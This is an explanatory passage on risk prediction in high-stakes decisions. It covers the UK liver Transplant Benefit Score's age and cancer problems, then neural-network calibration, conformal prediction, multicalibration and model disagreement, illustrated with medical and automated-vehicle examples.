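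SOFA-2, the 2025 update to SOFA, keeps the six organ systems and the 0-to-4 scale but changes the thresholds and definitions, especially for the lungs, circulation and kidneys. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports that SOFA-2's original c-statistic was 0.79, against 0.77 for the old score. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* found similar calibration across recorded racial groups, but the 14% of patients with no recorded race had about 1.9 times the predicted odds of death. SOFA-2 still leaves out age, so a hospital that rationed ventilators with it could again give a 30-year-old and an 85-year-old the same priority.

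## The algorithm that allocates livers in the United Kingdom

British hospitals have relied on a survival prediction to allocate many donated livers since March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, reported 781 people on the liver list in its 2024–25 report. Moving one of them up the list makes someone else wait longer, with a higher risk of dying before a transplant. Raj Prasad, a surgeon in Leeds, wrote in *The Lancet* in 2023 that any change to the rules means "causing harm to one to help another".

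The software ranks adults waiting for livers from donors who died of brain injuries. Such donors provide about half of all donor livers, according to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the nearest transplant centre gets the first offer and its doctors choose the patient. Children, people whose livers have suddenly failed and a few other groups come ahead of the ranked list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that patients ranked by the software had received 2,389 livers by September 2025, not counting the first wave of COVID-19.

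### The Transplant Benefit Score

For each liver, the software gives every eligible patient a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation from the launch, defines the score as the area between two survival curves over five years. One curve gives the patient's chance of still being alive at each moment if they receive this liver, and the other gives the chance if they stay on the list without a transplant. The area under a survival curve is the expected time alive, so:

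score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The original formula used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests and tumour size, and six about the donor, including age and cause of death.

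Suppose a liver would suit both a woman of 30 and a man of 65. The table gives invented chances that each will still be alive.

| Time from now | Woman, with transplant | Woman, without | Man, with transplant | Man, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 94% | 70% | 92% | 35% |
| 2 years | 92% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| 3 years | 90% | 35% | 87% | 4% |
| 4 years | 88% | 25% | 84% | 2% |
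| 5 years | 86% | 20% | 82% | 0% |
| Expected years alive | 4.57 | 2.40 | 4.44 | 1.03 |

The bottom row is the sum of the average chances of being alive during each year. For the woman without a transplant, that is 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.425 + 0.30 + 0.225, or 2.40 years. A transplant would give her 2.17 more years within the five-year window, so her score is about 790 days. It would give the man 3.41 more years, for a score of about 1,250 days, so he gets the offer.

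### Benefit after the fifth year

Suppose that patients like the woman who are alive five years after a transplant live another 25 years on average, while patients like the man live another ten. Without a transplant, the few women alive after five years live another two. Over a lifetime, the transplant would give the woman about 23 more years and the man about 12, but the score counts only survival in the first five years.

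A better match between the woman and the liver couldn't raise her score to the man's. Even if the transplant guaranteed that she would live all five years, she would gain only 2.60 years (5 − 2.40), less than the man's 3.41. Her score can pass his only if her expected survival without a transplant falls.

*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, a Princeton-led analysis by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, explains why this happens so often. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so most groups can expect to live about 4.5 of those years. This makes the first term of the score nearly the same for everyone, so the ranking depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without a transplant.

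The agency's own simulation before the launch gave results in the same direction. It applied four rules to the 1,287 patients who joined the list in 2013 and that year's 629 donors.

| Rule for choosing the patient | Died or became too ill | Total years of life |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme then in use | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need: shortest survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility: longest survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
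| Benefit: the difference between the two | 48 | 5,262 |

The benefit rule performed best in the simulation, but it added only 1.4% more years of life than the need rule and prevented no more deaths. In 2013 the agency had asked a working group for the rule with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it, and the benefit rule met both aims. The simulation had to predict what would have happened to patients who received a liver only under the new rule, so errors in the survival models could have affected the comparison too.

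The developers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned them that the limit would understate the benefit to young adults. Narayanan and colleagues could find no explanation for why the developers did not fix the problem, and suggest that the developers may not have realised how large it was.

### What happened to younger patients

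In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. According to Narayanan and colleagues, she discovered by accident that her place in the queue would depend on a score. Her doctors knew little about it and couldn't override it, and she had no right of appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually used a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team to see how her age affected her score.

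Some patients under 45 do score high enough for priority, although Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that they never could, however ill they were. The agency replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, each as the patient in the country who would benefit most, and that another 285 had received them by other routes. But these figures don't show how ill the 133 had to become before they reached the top of the ranking.

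A 2024 study by Attia, Webb and others, which seven patient groups quote in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), modelled the scores of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, using synthetic data for some of the inputs. The younger and older patients had the same median score on UKELD, a blood-test measure of severity that most centres used to rank patients before 2018.

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
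|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Nearly all of the gap in scores comes from the predictions for patients who don't get a transplant. Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to be likely to get an offer. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to score that high.

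Younger patients also wait longer than patients over 60, by an average of 156 days according to a BBC report quoted in Superpunch's *The UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm discriminated against young people* (2024). A longer wait isn't necessarily more dangerous, because a patient with a better outlook can survive it. According to the Edinburgh study, death rates became equal across ages after the scheme began, which suggests that older patients had previously faced greater danger.

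But waiting harms patients in ways that a survival score leaves out. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after more than three years on the list, told the patient groups about being too ill by the second year to work or do much except nap on the sofa. The groups want the scheme to take quality of life into account.

### Patients with liver cancer

The score had a different problem with hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer found in nearly a fifth of adults who join the non-emergency list. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, found that the score predicted longer survival without a transplant for patients with this cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. The longer a patient is expected to survive without a transplant, the lower their score. Narayanan and colleagues report that cancer patients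 rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer. Their models of survival on the waiting list used 660 cancer patients and 3,859 others. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients may have been younger or healthier in ways the models didn't include. The error appears only when someone enters the same patient into both formulas, once with cancer and once without.

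Treatment can also make a risk look smaller in the data a model learns from. Narayanan and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to develop complications. These patients did have fewer complications, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care. Data from a liver waiting list could be distorted in a similar way, because doctors used to give livers to the sickest patients, and nobody can observe how long those patients would have lived without a transplant.

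The cancer model for survival after a transplant used data from even fewer patients (430), so individual scores could be as unstable as those from the small medical models described earlier. Yet the software calculates each score to five decimal places of a day, which is less than a second of predicted life. This false precision does little harm by itself, because choosing wrongly between patients with nearly equal scores makes little difference, as with the biopsy decision close to its threshold.

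### Deaths on the waiting list

The strongest evidence for the scheme is that fewer patients now die while waiting. The table uses the agency's figures for adults on the non-emergency list. The middle columns count both patients who died and those whom doctors removed from the list because they had become too ill. Each year starts on 20 March.

| Joined the list | Died or too ill within one year | Died or too ill within two years | Transplant within one year |
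|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 11% | 14% | 65% |
| 2015–16 | 10% | 12% | 67% |
| 2016–17 | 11% | – | 71% |
| 2018–19 (new scheme) | 6% | 9% | 74% |
| 2019–20 | 8% | 9% | 70% |
| 2020–21 | 12% | 14% | 61% |
| 2021–22 | 9% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022–23 | 9% | 12% | 60% |
| 2023–24 | 8% | 13% (first half) | 61% |
| 2024–25 (first half) | 8% | – | 62% |

The share of all patients in the table who died or became too ill within a year fell from 10.9% to 8.6%. With about 960 people joining the list each year, that is about 23 fewer such cases a year. This is an achievement, especially because since 2020 patients have been less likely to get a transplant within a year than they were before the scheme. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, some of whom work for the agency, also found that patients in the scheme's first two years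 lived longer from the day they joined the list, with no loss of survival after surgery.

The two-year figures are less encouraging. The share fell from 12.9% to 11.1% overall, but for patients who joined from March 2022 onward it was 12% to 13%, about the same as before the scheme. Some of the improvement at one year may therefore reflect outcomes that were only delayed.

It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from the score, because the agency switched from regional to national sharing the day it introduced the score. National sharing let very ill patients receive livers from anywhere in the country. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this change, or a better measure of need, explains the fall in deaths. A national list ranked by need alone might have done about as well, as it did in the simulation.

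### An accurate prediction of the wrong outcome

The cancer problem appears to be an inaccurate probability estimate, which researchers can detect by checking calibration among cancer patients. The agency updated the formulas in October 2022 to correct the bias, but the patient groups were still asking in 2025 whether the change had worked.

The five-year limit would be a problem even if every probability were right, because the fault is in the choice of outcome. In the example of the woman and the man, we assumed the survival chances were correct, and the man still got the liver although the woman had more years to gain. A calibration check on five-year survival would show no error at any age, and another 10,000 five-year records wouldn't change the ranking. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists more years of life as one of the scheme's aims, but the score counts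 only the years within the five-year limit.

Predictions over a longer window would be less certain. Doctors already find it hard to predict how long someone will live after a transplant, and a 25-year forecast would rest on patients who had their operations decades ago. But choosing between the woman and the man doesn't require a precise forecast, because she would gain more than he would as long as women like her who survived the first five years lived at least another 11 and a half years on average, less than half the assumed 25.

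Some people would still defend the limit because it values the next five years of an old person's life the same as the next five of a young person's, while a lifetime score would rank the younger patient higher in most cases. That is a respectable moral view, but it isn't the reason the developers gave. Counting MAIS3+ injuries raises the same question for cars of how to weigh young people against old, and better injury curves alone can't answer it.

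The two kinds of error can also occur together. The score may exaggerate how quickly older patients die without a transplant. Biases in waiting-list data could limit its accuracy, according to the Edinburgh study. If the score does exaggerate this risk, younger patients lose out both because the probability is wrong and because the score predicts the wrong outcome.

### The case against deciding by prediction

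The Princeton-led group had already criticised such systems in *Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan. They argued that using predictions to make decisions about people has recurring flaws, and that institutions should reject the practice in many cases. One flaw is that the outcome a model predicts differs from the outcome people care about. They expect this mismatch nearly everywhere, because the real goal is almost always hard to measure. For livers, it was hard to measure because long-term records were scarce.

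In their liver analysis, they also object that some predictions are too weak to justify how institutions use them, as when courts jail defendants before trial on forecasts barely better than a coin flip. This objection has less force here because survival with liver disease is more predictable. Their more serious objection is the lack of any override or appeal, since a patient like Meredith could not challenge a score that ignored most of the years she stood to gain from a transplant.

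Narayanan and colleagues also object that predictive scores favour whatever is easy to calculate. A committee can more easily agree to maximise survival than decide how much priority to take from patients who drank or give to people born with liver disease. They don't reject maximising survival, but they want the public to make that choice openly. They see no obvious case for scrapping the liver algorithm and concentrate on repairing it.

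Defenders of the score can reply that the scheme it replaced also relied on fallible judgement. Centres got the first offer of livers from their own area, so a patient's chances depended partly on where they lived. Most centres ranked patients by UKELD, also a statistical formula, and doctors made the final choice. Narayanan and colleagues accept that doctors traditionally made such decisions without much formal reasoning or accountability. An explicit formula is easier to check, because researchers can test it on invented cases. Attia and colleagues did this by giving the software an imaginary patient with and without cancer, a test nobody could have run on the private judgements of doctors at seven hospitals.

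However, an error in the formula affects patients in every hospital, while a doctor who sees that a young patient keeps missing out can offer them the next suitable liver. Doctors can still do this with livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. PSC Support's *NLOS* describes this freedom as a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a bile-duct disease often diagnosed in people in their twenties and thirties. But these livers are roughly twice as likely to fail, so patients disadvantaged by the score may avoid a longer wait only by accepting a riskier organ.

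### Revisions and the 2025 review

The agency has changed the scheme several times. In May 2023 it removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for patients without cancer. It has also raised the share of livers that a random draw sends to patients with rarer conditions, from 3% at the launch to 10% now. The software ranks these patients by waiting time. In September 2019 an untested alteration to the software accidentally affected which patients appeared in the rankings, and it took eight days to remove.

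A full review followed in 2025. According to PSC Support, the draft report recommended a score based on need that includes quality of life and more clinical information than UKELD contains. It also recommended an appeals process, a public calculator and extra points for patients with certain diagnoses. The new score would not use age as an "unadjusted variable".

The present score already measures mostly need, so how it treats age could matter more than switching from benefit to need. Ignoring age will leave more older patients to die waiting if they really do die much sooner without a transplant, but it will remove an error if the present models exaggerate the difference. Narayanan and colleagues would rather keep age and either collect better data or adjust the ranking until the ages of recipients match what society considers fair.

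In December 2025, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe appears to be a co-author of the 2023 paper that exposed the cancer problem. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in July 2026, still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

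## Probabilities from neural networks

Researchers could test the British liver score on an invented patient because the score is a formula they can write out. Many newer estimates come from neural networks, which adjust thousands or millions of internal numbers until their outputs fit the training data. Self-driving cars use networks to recognise pedestrians and forecast where they will go, and the Tsinghua planner used one to predict drivers' injuries. A network that chooses between categories usually gives each one a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1, as probabilities do. This does not make them calibrated.

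### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities for yes-or-no questions. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed that newer networks, which were larger and more accurate, were overconfident.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" uses a measure called the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose a network gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its error is 5 percentage points. The error was 16.5 points for a 110-layer network that sorted small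 photographs into 100 categories. An older five-layer design had an error of 4.9 points on the same photographs, though it classified fewer of them correctly.

This is probably because training continues after a network has learned to label nearly all its training images correctly. From then on, the easiest way to improve the training score is to raise the confidence of answers that are already right. In one run, this late phase reduced wrong answers on new images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities less accurate.

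Guo and colleagues found that a very simple correction, temperature scaling, worked best on most of their image tasks. For a yes-or-no question it is:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Here z is the network's raw score and T is the temperature, a single number chosen to fit a set of cases kept out of training. With T = 1 the probability doesn't change. With T = 2, a raw score of 3 gives 82% instead of 95%. Scaling reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3. It left accuracy unchanged, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which category scores highest.

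Medical statisticians make nearly the same adjustment when they correct a calibration slope. The chest-pain model with a slope of 0.63 needed a temperature of about 1.6 (1/0.63). But that model also overestimated risk in general, which temperature scaling can't correct. For a yes-or-no outcome, a temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, so with T = 2 a 1% risk of serious injury becomes 9%. Platt scaling, an older method, also adds a constant that can raise or lower every risk, which makes it a better choice for rare harms.

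### What happens when conditions change

Engineers choose the temperature using cases that resemble the training data. A car may then encounter snow, a new type of scooter or a city with different driving habits. Statisticians call this difference between training and use a distribution shift.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested how well several methods cope when the test data differ from the training data. They trained networks on ordinary photographs, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, across all the distorted sets for a task with ten categories.

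| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |

Temperature scaling still reduced the error on these photographs, but in a quarter of the distorted sets the remaining error was 18 points or more. On a separate task, predicting clicks on advertisements, the researchers randomly replaced some of the inputs, and scaling raised the median error from 9.7 points to 11.3.

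An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks that started training from different random numbers. Those probabilities tend to be similar for familiar images and to differ for unfamiliar ones, so the average becomes less confident when conditions change. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Even so, an 11-point error would matter a great deal to a planner comparing a 20% risk with a 30% one.

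Much simpler models, such as CRASH, also became less well calibrated when applied to new patients. Developers can choose a new temperature for each setting, but they need outcomes from that setting to do so, and data on serious injuries accumulate slowly.

### Recent road forecasts and medical estimates

The advice has changed little since then. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that modern networks, including transformers, the design behind language models, can be overconfident. It calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective correction after training.

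Planners calculate collision probabilities from forecasts of road users' movements. Developers often measure how far these forecasts are from the actual paths instead of measuring their calibration. *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios* (Wei and Wang, 2024) presents a network whose forecasts feed into the same kind of harm formula as the Munich planner's. The average distance between its forecasts and the vehicles' actual paths was at least 28.9% lower than for competing networks in normal traffic, and at least 26.5% lower in crash scenarios.

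That is a large improvement, but distance doesn't measure whether the stated uncertainty is right. A network could halve the spread of its forecasts without moving their centres, and its distance score would stay the same. To check the spread, engineers can draw the area that should contain 90% of future positions and count how many fall inside. In the earlier cyclist example, the forecast used a standard deviation of 0.5 metres when the true figure was 0.55. If the forecast was equally overconfident in both directions, its 90% area would contain about 85% of positions, and a few hundred independent forecasts would usually be enough to detect the error. But the collision in that example required the cyclist to stray three standard deviations, which should happen about once in 750 forecasts. A network can pass the 90% test and still be wrong about how often such rare movements happen.

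Wei and Wang's training method could also distort the probabilities. In its later stages, it penalises the network for the risk in the scenes it predicts, including the risk to other vehicles. This may encourage safer plans for the car itself, but it could teach the network to underestimate the danger from other drivers.

Language models can also state a medical risk in words, such as a 30% chance that a patient will die within a month. The model produces that number as text, and the number needn't match the output of any formula fitted to patients' outcomes. Doctors can still check the calibration of these estimates, as they would for any other risk score, and recalibrate them by converting the percentages into log-odds and applying Platt scaling. Both steps require outcomes from patients like those the doctors intend to treat.

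### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single number with a range that comes with a guarantee. Suppose a network predicts how many days an injured person will spend in hospital, and its developers have kept 99 patients out of the training data. The most common version, split conformal prediction, then gives a 90% range in four steps:

1. Calculate how far the network's prediction was from the actual stay for each of the 99 patients.
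2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest, which is 90% of 99 + 1. Suppose it is six days.
4. Add and subtract six days from each new prediction. A patient with a predicted stay of ten days gets a range of 4 to 16 days.

If the new patient and the 99 others all come from the same population, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than six days. This guarantee holds for any network, accurate or not, because a less accurate network has larger errors and so gives wider ranges. It no longer holds under distribution shift, when the new patient comes from a different population than the others.

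The 90% is also an average over all patients, so it can hold even if the network predicts hospital stays badly for a small group, such as 50 patients with brittle bones among the next 1,000.

| Patients | Number | Stay within the range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle bones | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 880 | 93% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The method's guarantee still holds, but the range is wrong for most of the patients with brittle bones. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a more extreme possibility, in which a doctor's ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

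Developers can protect a group they have identified in advance by repeating the four steps within it. A 90% range needs at least nine held-out members of the group, because with eight the calculation requires a ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, and the range becomes infinite. A 99% range needs at least 99. These numbers are small, but the method helps only if the records show who belongs to the group, and records of car crashes rarely include bone density.

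### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for every individual

A patient would prefer a range that is right 90% or 95% of the time for people exactly like them. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the population. If people differ in continuous characteristics such as exact weight, so that no two are identical, a method with this guarantee would have to give ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

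Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible. Suppose a method must cover 95% of the people in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population, however anyone defines the subgroup. One crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% coverage overall. The ranges then miss at most 0.5% of the population, and even if all of those people belong to one subgroup containing 10% of the population, they make up only 5% of that subgroup. The researchers proved that no method offering this guarantee for every possible population can do essentially better. As the protected subgroups get smaller, the required overall coverage approaches 100% and the ranges become too wide to be useful.

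The data might contain nobody quite like the next patient. Without assumptions, a statistician can't rule out that people with exactly this patient's weight, age and symptoms differ sharply from people who are only slightly different in those respects. In practice, engineers assume that risk changes smoothly, so that crashes involving drivers of 69 and 71 provide information about a driver of 70. That assumption is usually reasonable, and the theorem no longer applies once it is made, but the guarantee then depends on the assumption. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) still treats these limits as fundamental and reviews methods that offer weaker guarantees.

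#### Ranges for a probability

Injury is often a yes-or-no outcome, and a conformal range for such an outcome isn't very useful. If a driver has a 20% risk of serious injury, predicting "no serious injury" is correct only 80% of the time, so a method that must be correct 90% of the time will often have to include both outcomes in its range. A planner needs a range for the probability itself, such as 15% to 25%.

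Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that such ranges can't become precise without assumptions, however many people are in the data. When no two people in the records are identical, we can't tell from outcomes alone whether the 100 drivers each had a 20% risk or 20 of them were certain to be injured, so a range that is valid in both cases must often stretch to 0% or 100%.

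Barber's formula gives the minimum average width of a risk range that is guaranteed without assumptions. If everyone's true risk is 20%, a range with 90% coverage must be at least 75 percentage points wide on average. If everyone's true risk is 1 in 10,000, the minimum is 5 in 10,000, five times the risk. A planner that needed such a guarantee for each person could almost never justify shifting risk from one person to another. That standard would also rule out nearly every medical risk score, so it is better to ask whether the assumptions behind an estimate are believable.

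### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires probabilities to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, such as older drivers, women and drivers of small cars, but not to be accurate for each individual.

The list has to include combinations of characteristics. Suppose a firm seat belt often injures light drivers, while a soft one lets heavy drivers hit the steering wheel. The table shows invented injury rates for 400 drivers, 100 in each combination.

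| | Firm belt | Soft belt | Both belts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light drivers | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Heavy drivers | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| All drivers | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A model that gives everyone a 20% risk is calibrated for light drivers, heavy drivers, firm belts and soft belts, but it is wrong by ten percentage points for every combination of driver weight and belt firmness. If the list of groups includes light drivers with firm belts, the algorithm finds the gap and raises their estimates to 30%. It makes similar corrections for any group and risk level where predictions and outcomes differ, until no large gaps remain.

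The amount of data needed depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. Measuring a 20% injury rate to within five percentage points, with the usual 95% interval, takes about 250 people. If a group makes up 5% of the records, researchers need about 5,000 records to find 250 members. Checking calibration at ten levels of risk within the group could take ten times as many records.

The number of people needed in each group grows much more slowly than the number of groups. Checking 1,000 groups instead of one creates more opportunities for false alarms, so each check has to be stricter. With the standard correction for multiple tests, each group then needs about 1,050 people instead of 250, roughly four times as many. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, similarly describe the data requirement as growing only modestly with the number of groups.

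For a planner that shifts risk, multicalibration is a more useful standard than calibration on average, but no algorithm can check calibration for a group that the records don't identify. Two multicalibrated models can also produce very different risk estimates for the same person.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The medical models built from small samples gave different estimates for the same patient because each version used different data. Neural networks can give different estimates even when they are trained on the same data.

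Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained sets of 50 networks to diagnose medical images. The networks in each set differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy within any of the main sets, apart from two networks in one set. But networks in the same set gave conflicting diagnoses for some images, ranging from 1.2% of images in one set for blood cells to 50% in one set for breast ultrasound.

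The 50% figure includes every image on which at least one of the 50 networks disagreed with the rest. Two networks chosen at random would disagree much less often. In theory, they should disagree about as often as each one is wrong, and similar networks were wrong about 11% to 15% of the time on breast ultrasound. Larger networks disagreed less when the extra size made them more accurate. But all 50 networks sometimes made the same mistake, so their agreement didn't prove that a diagnosis was correct.

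A hospital could run several networks and send the cases on which they disagree to a doctor. A car about to crash can't refer the decision to a person, but it could treat disagreement between its networks as a reason to brake in its lane instead of steering towards someone.

#### Three models and one blood clot

Small differences in probability can also lead to different decisions. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built five models from the same six facts about the same 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, 1,146 of whom had one. Three of the models, including a small neural network, had a c-statistic of 0.84.

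The researchers used a cut-off of 2%, because missing a clot can be fatal. Three models with the same c-statistic gave one patient different estimates of risk: 1.1% in an ordinary logistic regression, 1.2% in the neural network and 2.8% in a ridge regression, which pulls a model's coefficients towards zero. Only the ridge regression put this patient above the cut-off, and it put every other patient above it too. The ordinary regression put 31% of the patients without a clot below the cut-off.

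The researchers judged the neural network well calibrated, but about 5% of the patients it classed as clear of a clot had one. If it had cleared only patients with a predicted risk below 2%, and been calibrated for them, fewer than 2% of them should have had a clot. Either the network underestimated low risks or the published table used a different cut-off for it. A calibration plot can look good over most of its range even when the estimates are wrong near the threshold doctors use to make decisions.

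Estimates of how often models disagree also depend on how many models researchers compare. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports a gap between two clinical models in 5.7% of patient subgroups. When five models were compared, at least one pair had a gap in 42.4% of subgroups. The larger figure is less worrying because the five models were not all equally accurate. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of scores that predict reoffending, similarly concludes that disagreement may be far milder than worst-case calculations suggest.

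### Reconciling two models

Roth and colleagues showed that two people who accept the same data can't go on disagreeing about most individuals' probabilities. Nobody can check a disagreement about one individual's probability, so the researchers turn it into a disagreement about a group, which they can check against the data.

Suppose models A and B differ by more than ten percentage points for 1,000 of 10,000 drivers. For 600 of those 1,000, A gives the higher risk, with an average of 30% compared with B's 15%. The two averages can't both be right, and the records can show which is wrong. If 168 of the 600 drivers were seriously injured, the true rate was 28%. B's average was 13 points too low, so its owner adds 13 points to its estimates for these drivers.

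The correction always makes B more accurate. It lowers B's mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) by the group's share of all drivers times the square of the correction, which here is 0.06 × 0.13², or about 0.001. The two people then look for the next large disagreement and repeat the process. Since the error can't fall below zero, they must eventually stop, and by then the two models give similar predictions for almost all drivers.

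In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure 4,517 times on data about crime, income and credit. Each run took one to seven rounds, although the theoretical limit was never below 344. In nearly every run, no disagreement remained.

"Zero" is a loose description here, because the researchers counted two predictions as agreeing if they were within 20 percentage points. Predictions of a 10% and a 29% risk of serious injury would count as agreeing, and that difference could easily change which way a car steers. The order in which the researchers reconciled several models also affected the result. On one dataset, the final model's mean squared error was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another.

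Behzad and colleagues also prove that if one of the two models is accurate for a minority group, reconciliation will preserve much of that accuracy. But the proof applies only to groups above a minimum size, which depends on how closely the models must agree. With the settings in their experiments, that minimum is 97% of the population. Requiring closer agreement would extend the guarantee to smaller groups, but it would require more data and possibly more rounds.

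Reconciliation makes models agree, but Roth and colleagues stress that agreement isn't the same as truth. Two models can agree perfectly and both fail to identify the drivers with brittle bones. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) extends the method so that the models also lead to the same decisions, which is closer to what a planner needs. Those decisions can still be wrong if both models lack the same information.

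The models' predictions will also still conflict for some people. Roth and colleagues discuss an imaginary person called Kasey, who is among the last 1% for whom this happens. They suggest giving such people extra attention from experts, or the benefit of the doubt by using whichever prediction favours them. This works for a parole hearing or a loan, but it works less well when a car chooses between a cyclist and an oncoming driver, because giving one the benefit of the doubt can put the other in more danger, and the predictions may conflict for both.

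### Checking a 1-in-10,000 risk

All these methods depend on comparing predictions with outcomes, which is much harder when the outcome is rare. For example, if a network estimates that an emergency swerve has a 1-in-10,000 chance of seriously injuring an oncoming driver, the manufacturer would find it hard to tell whether the true figure is 2 in 10,000.

After 10,000 swerves, the manufacturer should expect one injury if the estimate is right and two if the true risk is double that. This barely tests the estimate, because even at the doubled risk there is a 41% chance of one injury or none.

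After 100,000 swerves, the expected number of injuries is 10 if the estimate is right and 20 if the true risk is double. The manufacturer could decide to reject the estimate if there are 16 or more injuries. If the estimate is right, this happens by chance about 5% of the time. If the true risk is double, it happens about 84% of the time. So a reasonably reliable check takes roughly 100,000 swerves. The same rule can tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk with only 100 cases, because that is enough to expect about ten injuries.

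Checking calibration within a group takes even longer. If 5% of the oncoming drivers are over 75, the fleet needs about two million swerves to check the estimate for them. A planner that shifts risk also has to compare two people's risks, and often neither is known. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a risk of 2 in 10,000 in one group and 1 in 10,000 in another, researchers need about 180,000 cases in each group.

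The usual summary measures are too coarse to check estimates of risks this small. Doubling an estimate of 1 in 10,000 changes the expected calibration error by at most 0.01 percentage points. In the best-known example, the error remaining after temperature scaling was 1.3 percentage points, more than a hundred times the risk itself.

Automated vehicles have far fewer crash records than these numbers require. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used 1,477 crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. If 1% of such crashes caused a severe injury, the set would contain about 15 severe-injury crashes, barely enough to notice a doubling overall and far too few to check cyclists or older people separately.

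Li and colleagues added artificial crashes with the rarer injury levels and used a committee of models, built only from real crashes, to reject implausible ones. This helped their network recognise minor injuries and made its accuracy more even across injury levels. But artificial crashes can't show how often severe injuries happen, so a network trained on them, like the Tsinghua one, still needs recalibrating on real crashes.

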